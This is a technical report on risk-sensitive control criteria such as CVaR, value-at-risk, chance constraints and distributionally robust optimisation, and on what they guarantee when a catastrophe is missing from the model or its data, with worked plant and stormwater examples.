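# What risk-sensitive criteria guarantee about catastrophes outside the model

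## What does it mean for a catastrophe to lie outside the model?

Risk-sensitive control is the design of autonomous systems, such as vehicles, robots and water networks, to avoid rare, severe losses as well as perform well on average. Much of its mathematics comes from finance and operations research, where investors and planners wanted a single number for how bad a bad outcome could be. The engineer lists what may happen, assigns a probability and a loss to each possibility, and picks the behaviour that minimises some summary of the losses, called the risk criterion or risk measure.

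Risk-sensitive criteria fall between two older traditions, which *Risk-averse autonomous systems* (Wang and Chapman, 2021) describes. The risk-neutral tradition minimises the average loss and ignores the rest of the loss distribution. The worst-case tradition minimises the largest loss that a bounded disturbance can cause. Worst-case design has served the aerospace industry very well, but it needs bounds that somebody can state with confidence, and it tends to be extremely cautious. *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?* (Majumdar and Pavone, 2017) illustrates the problems with both traditions using a self-driving car. Few passengers would be happy with a car that does not crash on average, and a car whose goal was never to crash would never leave the garage. *Risk-Aware Robotics* (Akella, Dixit and colleagues, 2024) surveys the use of risk-sensitive criteria in planning routes, controlling motion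 and verifying controllers.

All these criteria take their inputs from a model, which consists of a list of outcomes, a probability distribution over them and, usually, the data used to estimate that distribution. The worst harm may be missing from any of the three, and the consequences depend on which one it is missing from.

### The parts of a risk calculation

Majumdar and Pavone set out the calculation for a robot with finitely many possible outcomes. The *outcome space* $\Omega$ contains every outcome that the model can represent. The *reference distribution* $P$ gives each outcome $\omega$ a probability $P(\omega)$, and the *loss* $Z$ gives it a number $Z(\omega)$, larger for worse outcomes. The loss is random because the outcome is. A risk measure $\rho$ turns this random loss into one number, $\rho(Z)$. Majumdar and Pavone suggest thinking of this number as a deposit to pay for the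 damage, which an imaginary Robot Certification Agency demands from the robot's owner before the robot may operate. A risk-neutral agency would ask for the average damage, and a very cautious one for the largest damage from any outcome in $\Omega$.

For a system that acts over time, an outcome is a whole history. *On Optimizing the Conditional Value-at-Risk of a Maximum Cost* (Chapman, Fauß and Smith, 2021) uses stormwater management as its application. Its outcome space is the set of all possible trajectories, each made up of the system's states, the control actions and a running record of the costs from the first step to the last. With two storage tanks, the state is the pair of water levels, and the loss can be the furthest that either level rises above its desired range.

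A *policy* $\pi$ is the rule the controller uses to pick its actions. The policy, the starting state and the system's dynamics, including the probabilities of rain, together determine a single distribution over trajectories. The designer therefore chooses a distribution of losses by choosing a policy, and $Z_\pi$ denotes the random loss under $\pi$.

The formulas give an answer for any $P$ the designer supplies, whether or not it is true. Rockafellar (2007), in *Coherent Approaches to Risk in Optimization Under Uncertainty*, describes the probability measure as "a technical device rather than a philosophical statement", and allows that it may be only a starting point.

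### The criteria

Throughout, α is the fraction of cases counted as the worst, so α = 0.05 means the worst 5 per cent. A fair die can serve as an example of a model, with the number rolled as the loss and α = 0.25.

The *expected loss* is the average of the losses, weighted by their probabilities:

$$E_P[Z]=\sum_{\omega\in\Omega}P(\omega)\,Z(\omega).$$

For the die it is 3.5.

*Value-at-risk* (VaR) is the smallest loss level that $Z$ exceeds with probability at most α:

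$$\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(Z)=\min\{z : P(Z>z)\le\alpha\}.$$

The die shows more than 5 with probability 1/6, which is below 0.25, and more than 4 with probability 1/3, which is above 0.25, so its VaR is 5. VaR marks where the worst fraction of outcomes begins but does not measure how large the losses are beyond that point, so it would still be 5 if the six stood for a loss of 600.

*Conditional value-at-risk* (CVaR), which finance also knows as expected shortfall, is the average loss over the worst fraction α of cases. A convenient formula for it is

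$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z)=\min_{s}\left\{s+\frac{1}{\alpha}\,E_P[\max(Z-s,\,0)]\right\}.$$

The value $s=\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(Z)$ attains this minimum, so CVaR equals VaR plus $1/\alpha$ times the expected excess over VaR. For the die, this is 5 + 4 × 1/6, or about 5.67. If rolling a six meant a loss of 600, CVaR would be about 402.

When losses take only a few separate values, the "worst fraction" may not end exactly between two of them. On the die, five and six together have probability 1/3, more than the quarter set by α, while six alone has only 1/6. Rockafellar's definition splits the probability sitting at the boundary value (an "atom") and keeps just enough of it to fill the fraction, which here means all of the six and half of the five. Accident losses often have such atoms, and averaging over every case at or above the VaR would then give a different number.

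A *chance constraint* sets a limit $c$ and requires that the loss exceed it with at most a given probability:

$$P(Z>c)\le\alpha.$$

The chance constraint is equivalent to $\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(Z)\le c$. Majumdar and Pavone consider it suitable for yes-or-no events such as a collision, but not where the size of the loss matters, because a slight overrun and an enormous one count equally as violations. Keeping CVaR below $c$ is stricter because CVaR is never smaller than VaR, so a policy that meets the CVaR limit also meets the chance constraint.

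An *ambiguity set* $\mathcal P$ is a set of distributions that the designer regards as possible, over which a decision answers for its worst case. *Distributionally robust optimization* (DRO) looks for the policy that does best under the worst member of the set:

$$\min_{\pi}\ \sup_{Q\in\mathcal P}\ E_Q[Z_\pi].$$

In this formula the outcomes are the things that the designer does not control, such as rainfall or demand, and the policy enters through the loss. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, trace the approach to Herbert Scarf's work of 1958 on a newsvendor who knows only the mean and variance of demand. Many later versions start from a reference distribution and admit every distribution near it:

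$$\mathcal P=\{Q : D(Q,P)\le\varepsilon\},$$

where $D$ measures the discrepancy between two distributions and ε sets the size of the set. *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Diffusion Ambiguity Modeling* (2025) starts from a ball of this kind. The choice of $D$ matters a great deal for harms outside the model, since some choices (the φ-divergences, as *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Generative Ambiguity Modeling* (2026) points out) confine the whole set to the outcomes that $P$ already allows.

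Notation varies between authors. Rockafellar uses α for the confidence level, so his 0.95 corresponds to 0.05 in the formulas above. Akella and colleagues write β for the worst fraction. *Risk-Aware Robot Control in Dynamic Environments Using Belief Control Barrier Functions* (2025) uses a quantity whose low values are bad, so it takes VaR and CVaR from the lower end of the distribution.

### Missing, excluded or unseen

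The two stormwater tanks can illustrate three situations that people often group together as "events the model did not foresee". The details below are hypothetical.

Suppose that holding the water high for weeks weakens a tank wall until it collapses onto a street. The model's outcomes are histories of water levels and control actions, and none of them includes a collapsed wall. Because the collapse is not in the outcome space $\Omega$, it has no probability or loss to correct. No criterion can account for it until someone enlarges $\Omega$.

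Now suppose that the designer assumed an upper bound on rainfall. The model includes a state in which the water is far above the rim, and the loss function assigns that state a large number, but its probability is zero because no rainfall that $P$ permits would produce it. The repair is smaller in principle, since the designer only has to move some probability to heavier rainfall, but the model gives no basis for deciding how much.

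A pure worst-case rule treats the missing harm and the excluded harm differently. If the rule takes the largest loss over a finite list of outcomes, it counts the overflow in full, whatever its probability, but still omits the collapsed wall. This difference largely disappears in models with infinitely many outcomes. As Rockafellar notes, the worst case in those models has to be the *essential* upper bound, which ignores sets of outcomes with probability zero. The term *unmodelled outcome* therefore covers both harm that is absent from $\Omega$ and harm to which $P$ gives no weight.

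The remaining possibility is that the catastrophe is missing from the data. Suppose the designer has thirty years of rainfall records, and the local climate can produce a heavier storm than any they contain. That storm is an *unseen outcome*, meaning one that the process generating the data can produce but the sample does not include. Whether it is also an unmodelled outcome depends on how the designer gets from the records to $P$. A smooth curve with a long upper tail gives the storm some probability, though the figure depends on the shape of the curve and not on any observed storm of that size. The empirical distribution gives each of $n$ recorded cases probability $1/n$ and everything else zero, so the unseen storm has probability zero. Kuhn and colleagues describe the empirical distribution as the typical reference distribution for ambiguity sets built around one, so giving unseen outcomes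 zero probability is ordinary practice.

A model can also represent a harm but assign it the wrong loss, as when the loss function gives an injured pedestrian the same loss as a short delay. This is a different fault from leaving the harm out of the model, and it calls for different remedies.

### Known and unknown unknowns

The best-known terms for this subject, "known unknowns" and "unknown unknowns", come from Donald Rumsfeld, then US secretary of defense, who used them at a news briefing in February 2002. *Steps Toward Robust Artificial Intelligence* (Dietterich, 2017), a presidential address to the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, gives them a more technical meaning. The known unknowns are the uncertain aspects of the world that a computer can reason about explicitly. The designer identifies the uncertain variables, defines a joint probability distribution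 over them and draws inferences from observations. The unknown unknowns are the aspects of the world that the system's models do not capture.

Rumsfeld was talking about what people know, whereas Dietterich's definition concerns what is in the model. An engineer may know that tank walls can fail but leave them out of the model because the equations are hard or the deadline is near. A collapse is then an unknown unknown for the controller under Dietterich's definition, even though the engineer knew it could happen. Fixing this kind of omission only requires somebody to write down what the staff already know, while other omissions require a discovery.

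Dietterich's two categories also do not exactly match the three situations above. The collapsed wall is clearly an unknown unknown. The overflow with probability zero is closer to what he treats separately as a place where the model is explicitly incorrect, because the model includes the event but gives it the wrong probability. A record storm to which a fitted curve gives positive probability is an ordinary known unknown, however poor the estimate. The label "unknown unknown" is therefore too coarse for working out what a criterion guarantees.

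He classifies CVaR, along with robust optimization, as a technique for known unknowns. It belongs there because minimising CVaR also protects against limited errors in the modelled probabilities of moving from one state to another. For unknown unknowns he turns to other ideas, including detecting that a model has failed and keeping several different methods in reserve.

Dietterich thinks a designer cannot avoid the problem by building a complete model, and gives two reasons. The first is that nobody can model everything, a difficulty that AI researchers long ago divided into two problems. The *qualification problem* is that nobody can list all the preconditions of an action. A car engine starts only if there is enough fuel, the battery has enough power, each component works, there is no potato in the tail pipe, and so on without end. The *ramification problem* is that nobody can list all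 the consequences of an action. This second problem is perhaps more troubling for catastrophes, because a missed precondition typically makes the action fail, whereas an action with a missed consequence can succeed and do damage where nobody was looking.

His other reason is that a complete model would be undesirable even if it were possible. He offers a rough summary of the theory of machine learning:

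$$\text{error rate}\ \propto\ \frac{\text{model complexity}}{\text{training data size}}.$$

A model of every aspect of the world would be extremely complex, and learning its parameters would take an extremely large data set. With a fixed amount of data, a designer who keeps adding variables gets worse estimates overall. Designers are therefore often right to leave things out, and Dietterich concludes that every AI system will have to act without a complete and correct model of the world.

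The two reasons are not equally strong. The trade-off between complexity and data is a rule of thumb about models that learn their parameters, and an engineer who already knows of a failure can add it by hand, though they still have to get its probability from somewhere. The qualification problem is harder to avoid. A designer can group all the causes under "the engine does not start", but must then estimate the probability of a group whose members nobody has listed. Neither argument shows that what a particular model omits is catastrophic, and most omissions probably do about as little harm as the potato. But the arguments do rule out the reply that a sufficiently diligent designer will have listed everything.

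### A plant controller with a part missing from its model

Suppose the controller of an industrial plant has to choose between two policies, A and B. According to its model, A causes an accident with a loss of 10 in 5 per cent of runs, and B causes an accident with a loss of 8 in 3 per cent of runs. All other runs have no loss. But the model omits a part of the plant that B puts under strain. Under B, this part fails in one run out of 500 and causes a leak with a loss of 100,000. Policy A does not strain the part, so the model describes A correctly.

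| | Loss 0 | Loss 8 | Loss 10 | Loss 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A, in the model | 0.95 | 0 | 0.05 | not in the outcome space |
| Policy B, in the model | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0 | not in the outcome space |
| Policy A, in reality | 0.95 | 0 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Policy B, in reality | 0.968 | 0.03 | 0 | 0.002 |

By most ordinary standards this is a good model. It is exactly right about policy A and about the ordinary accidents of policy B, and its figure for B's harmless runs is off by 0.002. In the model, B's accidents are rarer and milder than A's, so every criterion defined above ranks B at least as high as A.

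In this example, the leak is missing from the outcome space. Small changes to the example would produce the other two situations without changing the true losses. If the designers had included the part but assumed it could not fail, the leak would be in the outcome space with probability zero. If they had included it and estimated its failure rate from a few hundred runs in which it happened not to fail, the leak would be an unseen outcome.

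## What do CVaR and chance constraints guarantee if the model gives the catastrophe probability zero?

At α = 0.05, policy A has a CVaR of 10 under the plant model and policy B has a CVaR of 4.8, so an engineer who trusts the model picks B. With the leak that the model omits, B's actual CVaR is about 4,005. No value of α changes the engineer's choice, including the smaller values that someone worried about rare accidents would naturally use. The reason is easiest to see when CVaR is written as a worst case over altered versions of the reference distribution.

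### CVaR as a worst case over reweighted outcomes

Suppose an imaginary adversary may multiply each modelled probability $P(\omega)$ by a factor $\xi(\omega)$, the density ratio. No factor may be negative or exceed $1/\alpha$, and the new probabilities must still add up to one. Within those rules the adversary makes the expected loss as large as possible, and the result is exactly CVaR:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z)=\max_{\xi}\left\{\sum_{\omega}\xi(\omega)P(\omega)Z(\omega)\;:\;0\le\xi(\omega)\le\frac{1}{\alpha},\ \sum_{\omega}\xi(\omega)P(\omega)=1\right\}.$$

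Mathematicians call this the *dual form*. For a finite list of outcomes, it follows in a few lines from the minimisation formula for CVaR, which goes back to Rockafellar and Uryasev, in *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk*. Write $Q$ for the reweighted distribution, so that $Q(\omega)=\xi(\omega)P(\omega)$. Then for any number $s$ and any permitted factors,

$$E_Q[Z]\;\le\;s+E_Q[\max(Z-s,0)]\;\le\;s+\frac{1}{\alpha}E_P[\max(Z-s,0)].$$

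The left inequality holds because $Z \le s+\max(Z-s,0)$, and the right one holds because no factor exceeds $1/\alpha$. Both hold for every $s$, so no reweighted average can exceed the minimum of the right-hand side over $s$, which is CVaR.

The adversary can also reach this ceiling. It gives the full factor $1/\alpha$ to every outcome with a loss above VaR and zero to every outcome below it. Outcomes exactly at VaR get whatever factor brings the total probability to one. With $s$ equal to VaR, both inequalities then become equalities. On the die with α = 0.25, factors can go up to 4. The adversary raises the probability of a six from 1/6 to 2/3 and puts the remaining third on the five. The average is 5.67, as before.

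The adversary can only multiply the model's probabilities, so an outcome with $P(\omega)=0$ keeps probability zero in every distribution over which CVaR takes the worst case, and an outcome missing from $\Omega$ has no term in the sum at all. Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, treat $1/\alpha$ as a budget for perturbing the model and note that the perturbations affect only events with nonzero probability. With continuous distributions, this restriction is called *absolute continuity*, which means that $Q$ gives probability zero to every set of outcomes to which $P$ gives probability zero. Chapman, Bonalli and colleagues (2021), in *Risk-sensitive safety analysis using Conditional Value-at-Risk*, include it explicitly when they write CVaR as a worst case over distributions.

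For outcomes that the model does allow, a CVaR limit gives a real guarantee about severity. Suppose losses are never negative, a policy satisfies $\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z)\le c$, and some event has modelled probability $p\le\alpha$ and a loss of at least $L$. The adversary can raise the event's probability to $p/\alpha$, so CVaR is at least $Lp/\alpha$, and therefore

$$L\le\frac{c\,\alpha}{p}.$$

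With α = 0.05 and a CVaR limit of 10, an event with a modelled probability of 1 in 100 can cause a loss of at most 50. The maximum loss is 250 at a probability of 1 in 500, and 500,000 at 1 in a million. It keeps rising as the modelled probability falls, and at probability zero the constraint places no limit on the loss.

In *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, Rockafellar and Uryasev (2002) extended CVaR to the discrete distributions that come from scenarios and finite samples, and described it as able to "quantify dangers beyond VaR". This is true only of dangers to which the model gives some probability, and a scenario model gives none to anything outside its listed scenarios.

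### Why a smaller α does not help

In the plant example, the model gives policy B a loss of 8 with probability 0.03. At α = 0.05 the adversary can raise that probability to 0.6, so the CVaR is 0.6 × 8 = 4.8. In reality the leak has probability 0.002, which the adversary can raise to 0.04. This adds 4,000, so the true CVaR is 4,004.8. Other values of α give the following CVaRs.

| α | Policy A, in the model and in reality | Policy B, in the model | Policy B, in reality |
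|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the mean) | 0.5 | 0.24 | 200.24 |
| 0.05 | 10 | 4.8 | 4,004.8 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 8 | 20,006.4 |
| 0.002 | 10 | 8 | 100,000 |
| approaching 0 | 10 | 8 | 100,000 |

Lowering α raises B's modelled figure from 0.24 to a maximum of 8, and A never becomes the better choice in the model. The gap between B's modelled and true figures grows from 200 to almost 100,000. An engineer who lowers α out of worry about unknown accidents gets a number that looks more conservative but understates the true value by more.

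The bottom row is the limit of CVaR as α goes to zero. This limit is the essential supremum, the largest loss that the model does not rule out. *Mean-ρ portfolio selection and ρ-arbitrage for coherent risk measures* (Herdegen and Khan, 2021) defines the "worst-case risk measure" this way. The same limit appears in control, where *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (Chow, Tamar and colleagues, 2015) gives an algorithm for minimising CVaR over time. At a risk level of zero, the algorithm takes the worst next state among those with positive probability. A state with a modelled probability of one in a trillion therefore counts in full, but one with probability zero is ignored.

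Switching to another standard risk measure does not remove the problem. The entropic value-at-risk, for example, replaces the cap on each factor with a limit on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) defines it so that every permitted distribution still gives probability zero to whatever the reference distribution excludes.

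A more general argument does not use the dual form. Herdegen and Khan require that, under every risk measure they consider, a position has no more risk than another if it does at least as well with probability one. If two positions differ only on a set of outcomes with probability zero, each does at least as well as the other with probability one, so their risks must be equal. The engineer could therefore include the leak in the plant model with probability zero and raise its loss from 8 to 100,000, or to any other number, without changing the result of any measure with this property. VaR, CVaR and the essential supremum all have it. The plain maximum over a finite list does not, which is why it could count the tank overflow that the rainfall model had excluded.

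Worst-case control over a bounded set of disturbances needs no probabilities, so it can cover an event that $P$ assigns probability zero if the event lies within the bounds. Wang and Chapman add that the bounds must not change over time in unanticipated ways.

### Robustness to errors in the transition probabilities

CVaR cannot account for harms to which the model gives probability zero, but it protects against a substantial class of modelling errors. The main result concerns *Markov decision processes*, the standard model of a system that acts over time. At each step the system is in some state, the controller picks an action, and the next state is drawn from a probability distribution that depends on both the state and the action. The model is largely a table of these transition probabilities, and any entry may be wrong.

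Chow and colleagues let an adversary multiply these entries, with a different multiplier $\delta_t$ at each step $t$. The altered entries must still form valid probabilities, and the product of the multipliers along any path through the states must not exceed a budget $\eta\ge1$:

$$\prod_{t=1}^{T}\delta_t(x_{t-1},x_t)\le\eta.$$

They show that the worst expected cost the adversary can cause equals the CVaR of the total cost in the original model, at level $\alpha=1/\eta$. A path's probability is the product of its transition probabilities, so the adversary changes it by the product of the multipliers along the path. The budget therefore caps the density ratio of every path at η, and the proof uses the dual form of CVaR, which has the same cap. Dietterich summarises the result as "Acting conservatively confers robustness!" and presents it to a general AI audience as a reason to favour cautious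 objectives.

At α = 0.05 the budget is 20, and whether it covers an error depends on how the accident happens. Suppose the model gives a pump a 0.001 probability of failing at each step, the true probability is 0.02, and failure ends the run. A path on which the pump fails uses the factor of 20 only once, and the multiplier for each step it survives is slightly below one, so the error stays within the budget however long the run lasts. Now suppose an accident requires five faults in succession, each twice as likely as the model assumes. The factors along that path multiply to 32, which exceeds the budget even though each error is small. Protection is therefore weaker for accidents that require a long chain of underestimated events, including events that share a cause but that the model treats as independent.

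The equality can fail if each multiplier depends only on the previous and next states, as Chow and colleagues write it, because this restriction can make the adversary weaker than the dual form assumes. For example, suppose a system tosses a fair coin, passes through a state that does not record the result, tosses another coin, and loses 1 for each head. At α = 3/4, the CVaR of the total loss is 4/3, but an adversary whose second choice cannot depend on the first toss can raise the expected loss only to 7/6. Exact equality holds if the multipliers may depend on the whole history of the run. The practical guarantee holds either way, because the restriction can only make CVaR overstate the worst expected loss.

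The guarantee also covers only the expected loss under the true probabilities, not the true CVaR. A designer who wants to guard against wrong probabilities and also limit the true tail has to split $1/\alpha$ into two factors, one for each. If every path's true probability is at most 4 times its modelled probability, the modelled CVaR at α = 0.05 bounds the true average loss over the worst fifth of cases, since 4 × 5 = 20, but not over the worst twentieth.

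The protection does not cover transitions to which the model gives probability zero. If the table gives probability zero to the step from "wall intact" to "wall collapsed", every path through that step has probability zero under every policy, whatever the multiplier.

Chow and colleagues also ran a simulation, with a more encouraging result than the theorem alone would suggest. A vehicle had to cross a grid of 64 by 53 cells with 80 obstacles. Each move cost 1, a collision cost 40 and ended the run, and 5 per cent of moves went to a random neighbouring cell. They computed a risk-neutral policy and a CVaR policy with α = 0.11 on the original map, then ran each policy 20 times on each of 20 altered maps, where each obstacle had moved to a neighbouring cell with probability one half. The risk-neutral policy failed in more than 120 of its 400 runs and the CVaR policy in 5. On successful runs,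 the CVaR policy's average cost was 18.878, about 4 per cent higher than the risk-neutral policy's 18.137.

The theorem does not cover this test, because moving an obstacle into an empty cell makes possible a collision that had probability zero on the original map, and no multiplier turns zero into a positive probability. The CVaR policy probably did well because it kept its distance from the mapped obstacles, and a displaced obstacle was never more than one cell from its mapped position. Caution about modelled harms can therefore also protect against unmodelled harms close to them. Keeping that distance would not have protected against an obstacle in the middle of open ground, and in the plant, caution about the modelled accidents leads to the policy that strains the missing part. The simulation covers only one terrain and one comparison of risk levels, so it is weak evidence of how often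 caution about modelled harms gives this extra protection.

Optimizing CVaR can also go wrong computationally, even with a perfect model. The algorithm that Chow and colleagues used adds the current risk level to the state and works backwards from the end of the run. Hau and colleagues found that it can return a suboptimal policy however finely it divides the risk levels. In the original problem, the adversary responds to the controller's policy. In the algorithm, the controller instead picks its action in each state after the adversary has divided the budget between states, which can make the controller's position look better than it is. Godbout and Durand show that the algorithm never makes a policy's CVaR look worse than it is, but may make it look better. The link between CVaR and robustness for a fixed policy does not depend on the algorithm. Methods that add the accumulated cost to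 the state, instead of the risk level, also avoid the problem.

### Chance constraints and severity

Suppose the plant's safety rule is a chance constraint that allows losses above 9 in at most 1 per cent of runs. Policy A fails because it has a 5 per cent chance of a loss of 10. Policy B passes both in the model, where no loss exceeds 8, and in reality, where the leak occurs in only 0.2 per cent of runs. The rule therefore forbids A over a loss of 10 but permits B, whose leak can cause a loss of 100,000. It would still permit B if the leak caused a loss of 100 million.

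Adding the missing part to the plant model with the right failure rate raises the CVaR of B at α = 0.05 to about 4,005, which makes A the better choice under CVaR. The correction changes nothing under the chance constraint, because B satisfies it with or without the missing part. It doesn't change VaR at α = 0.05 either. VaR is zero for both policies, in the model and in reality, because each policy runs without any loss at least 95 per cent of the time.

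In *Risk-Aware Stability, Ultimate Boundedness, and Positive Invariance*, Kishida (2022) criticises probabilistic versions of standard stability concepts in control engineering, such as the requirement that a system which starts inside a region stay there with at least a given probability. Kishida points out that definitions based on chance constraints cannot guarantee a small expected value in the cases that violate the constraint, and builds new definitions on CVaR instead.

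A designer can make chance constraints more sensitive to severity by using several of them. For example, an extra rule could allow losses above 1,000 in at most 0.01 per cent of runs. This would exclude policy B if the model included the leak. In the original model, B's probability of such a loss is zero, so B would pass the extra rule too.

### How far off can the figures be?

If the catastrophe is outside the model, the calculated figures can still bound the true ones, as long as we can put upper limits on the probability and size of what is missing. The derivation below is this report's own and uses only the minimisation formula for CVaR.

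Let $T$ be the true distribution. Suppose that the model errs only by omission, so that $T$ takes a total probability ε away from the modelled outcomes and puts it on unmodelled losses of at most $M$. Each modelled outcome then has a true probability no greater than its modelled one. Let $s$ be the modelled VaR, and assume that $M\ge s$. Because CVaR is a minimum over all values of $s$, using this particular $s$ gives an upper bound on the true CVaR:

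$$\begin{aligned}
\mathrm{CVaR}^{T}_\alpha(Z)&\le s+\frac{1}{\alpha}E_T[\max(Z-s,0)]\\
&\le s+\frac{1}{\alpha}\Big(E_P[\max(Z-s,0)]+\varepsilon(M-s)\Big)\\
&=\mathrm{CVaR}^{P}_\alpha(Z)+\frac{\varepsilon\,(M-s)}{\alpha}.
\end{aligned}$$

The true CVaR is therefore at most the modelled CVaR plus $\varepsilon(M-\mathrm{VaR})/\alpha$. For the chance constraint the corresponding bound is

$$T(Z>c)\le P(Z>c)+\varepsilon,$$

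because in the worst case all of the missing probability lies above the limit. For policy B, with ε = 0.002 and $M$ = 100,000, the CVaR bound is 4.8 + 4,000 = 4,004.8, which is exactly the true value. The bound on the probability of a violation is 0.002, which is also exact.

The chance constraint's guarantee depends only on ε. A designer who trusts some figure for ε can keep violations to at most 1 per cent of runs by requiring at most 1 per cent minus ε in the model. The CVaR guarantee also depends on $M$, and it divides the product of ε and $M$ by α, so at α = 0.01 each unit of expected loss missing from the model is multiplied by 100. The chance constraint therefore needs weaker assumptions, but it doesn't limit how bad the violations are.

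A published bound covers more kinds of error. *Bounding Conditional Value-at-Risk via Auxiliary Distributions with Bounded Discrepancies* (2025) compares two loss distributions whose cumulative probabilities differ by at most ε at every loss level, wherever the difference comes from. In the notation used here, with $M$ as an upper limit on both distributions and ε smaller than α, the bound is

$$\mathrm{CVaR}^{T}_\alpha(Z)\le\frac{\varepsilon}{\alpha}M+\Big(1-\frac{\varepsilon}{\alpha}\Big)\mathrm{CVaR}^{P}_{\alpha-\varepsilon}(Z).$$

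This bound assumes that the missing loss fills part of the worst fraction α and the modelled tail fills the rest. It also gives 4,004.8 for policy B, and it is never looser than the simpler bound above. If ε is as large as α, the missing loss can fill the whole tail and CVaR can reach $M$.

When losses have no obvious ceiling, statisticians usually make the weaker assumption that a moment of the distribution, such as the average squared loss, is limited. *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2026) shows that if the moment of order $1+\lambda$ is finite, the possible change in CVaR grows in proportion to $\varepsilon^{\lambda/(1+\lambda)}$, and that the moment assumption alone cannot give a better exponent. For the average squared loss, λ is 1, so the possible change grows with the square root of ε, and halving that change requires cutting ε to a quarter.

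However, the assumption must hold for the true distribution as well as for the model, which is a strong requirement. In the plant example, the average squared loss under policy B is 1.92 in the model and about 20 million in reality. An engineer who took the moment limit from the model would get a bound unrelated to the actual danger.

All these bounds need numbers that the model does not supply. Taken literally, the model of policy B implies that ε is zero and the largest possible loss is 8. An engineer may be able to estimate $M$ from other information, such as the quantity of chemicals stored on the site. The value of ε would have to come from data or judgement, and both have difficulties. ε also depends on the policy. In the plant it is zero for A and 0.002 for B, so running A would give no information about its value for B.

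The bound is also useful here only if ε is very small. In the model, B's CVaR is better than A's by 5.2. Suppose the engineer knows that the figure for A is right and that no accident can cost more than 100,000. For the bound to guarantee that B is at least as good as A, ε must be at most 0.05 × 5.2 / 100,000, or about one run in 385,000, but the true failure rate is one run in 500.

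## What can a sample say about catastrophes that never occurred in it?

The bounds on CVaR and on violations require a value for ε, the probability that the model leaves out. The most direct way to estimate it is to run policy B in the real plant and count the leaks. If the true leak rate is 0.002, the engineer should expect two leaks in 1,000 runs, but the probability of seeing none is $0.998^{1000}$, or about 13.5 per cent.

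### The rule of three

Suppose an event has probability ε in each run, the runs are independent, and $n$ of them pass without it. The probability of such a clean record is $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for ε gives

$$\varepsilon=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{\ln 20}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

If ε were larger than $3/n$, a clean sample of size $n$ would have a probability below 5 per cent. Statisticians therefore use $3/n$ as a 95 per cent upper confidence limit, known as the rule of three. The 95 per cent describes the method. Whatever the value of ε, at most 5 per cent of samples will be clean and give a limit below it. This does not mean that ε has a 95 per cent chance of being below the limit in this particular plant.

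After 1,000 clean runs the limit is 0.003, which is above the true rate. If the engineer also knows that no accident can cause a loss above 100,000, the simpler of the two CVaR bounds gives B a CVaR of at most 4.8 + 0.003 × 100,000 / 0.05, or about 6,005. Policy A's CVaR is 10, so 1,000 clean runs do not justify choosing B. Justifying B would require an ε of at most one in 385,000, which takes about 1.15 million clean runs. For the chance constraint, 299 clean runs are enough to show with 95 per cent confidence that losses above 9 occur in at most 1 per cent of runs, and B produces that many clean runs in a row about 55 per cent of the time.

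All of this works even if the engineer has not thought of the leak, because the event can be defined as "a loss above 9 from any cause", as long as somebody would notice the loss and record it. Real runs can therefore reveal harms missing from the outcome space, which no calculation inside the model can do. But a test long enough to find the leak will probably cause it, with a loss of 100,000 each time.

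### The total probability of unseen outcomes

The rule of three applies to an event that the engineer has fixed in advance. A related question is how much probability belongs to all the kinds of outcome that have not yet occurred, taken together. Statisticians call this total the *missing mass*. The standard estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, is

$$\text{missing mass}\approx\frac{N_1}{n},$$

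where $N_1$ is the number of kinds of outcome that occurred exactly once in $n$ runs. To see why, set one run aside and check whether its outcome also appears among the others. It is new to them only if it occurred once in the whole sample, so $N_1/n$ is the share of runs that would have been a surprise given the rest. On average this equals the missing mass of a sample of $n-1$ runs exactly, whatever the probabilities are. If a maintenance log of 1,000 runs contains twelve kinds of fault that each occurred once, the chance that the next run brings a new kind is roughly 1.2 per cent.

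The estimate works well when there are many rare kinds of outcome and badly when there is only one. Policy B has three outcomes: no loss, a loss of 8 and the leak. In 1,000 runs the first two will almost certainly occur many times. If the leak does not occur, $N_1$ is zero and so is the estimate, although the true missing mass is 0.002. If the leak occurs once, the estimate is 0.001, although the missing mass is now zero. The estimate is wrong in both of these cases, even though its average and the average missing mass are both about 0.00027. Many one-off faults in a log are a good reason to expect kinds of fault not yet seen, but their absence is poor evidence against a single rare catastrophe. The estimate also doesn't measure how much harm the unseen outcomes would do.

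### Choosing a design from sampled scenarios

Designers also use samples to choose a policy or design, not only to test one fixed in advance. *Uncertain convex programs* (Calafiore and Campi, 2005) works out what the sample then guarantees. Its method, the *scenario approach*, replaces a chance constraint with a finite list of ordinary ones. A design has $d$ adjustable numbers, such as the heights of the tank walls and the capacity of the pumps. The designer draws $n$ independent scenarios, such as storms, and computes the cheapest design that respects a safety limit in all of them. The violation probability $V$ of this design is the probability that it breaks the limit in a new scenario.

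A computer can solve this problem quickly if the set of acceptable designs is convex in each scenario, which means that any blend of two acceptable designs is also acceptable. Convexity also makes the guarantee possible. In a convex problem with $d$ adjustable numbers, at most $d$ scenarios are *support constraints*, meaning scenarios whose removal would change the solution. Now imagine drawing $n+1$ scenarios and setting one aside. The design computed from the other $n$ can break the limit in the one set aside only if that scenario is a support constraint of the full problem. Each of the $n+1$ scenarios is equally likely to be the one set aside, so

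$$E[V]\le\frac{d}{n+1}.$$

The same leave-one-out reasoning produces the estimate of the missing mass. With $d=1$ and thirty years of rainfall records, a wall just high enough for the worst recorded year has on average at most a 1 in 31 chance of being too low next year, if the years are independent and the climate is stable.

An average over samples is a weak guarantee for a designer who has only one of them. Campi and Garatti, in *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Uncertain Convex Programs*, give the probability that the sample was unlucky:

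$$\Pr(V>\varepsilon)\le\sum_{i=0}^{d-1}\binom{n}{i}\varepsilon^{i}(1-\varepsilon)^{n-i}.$$

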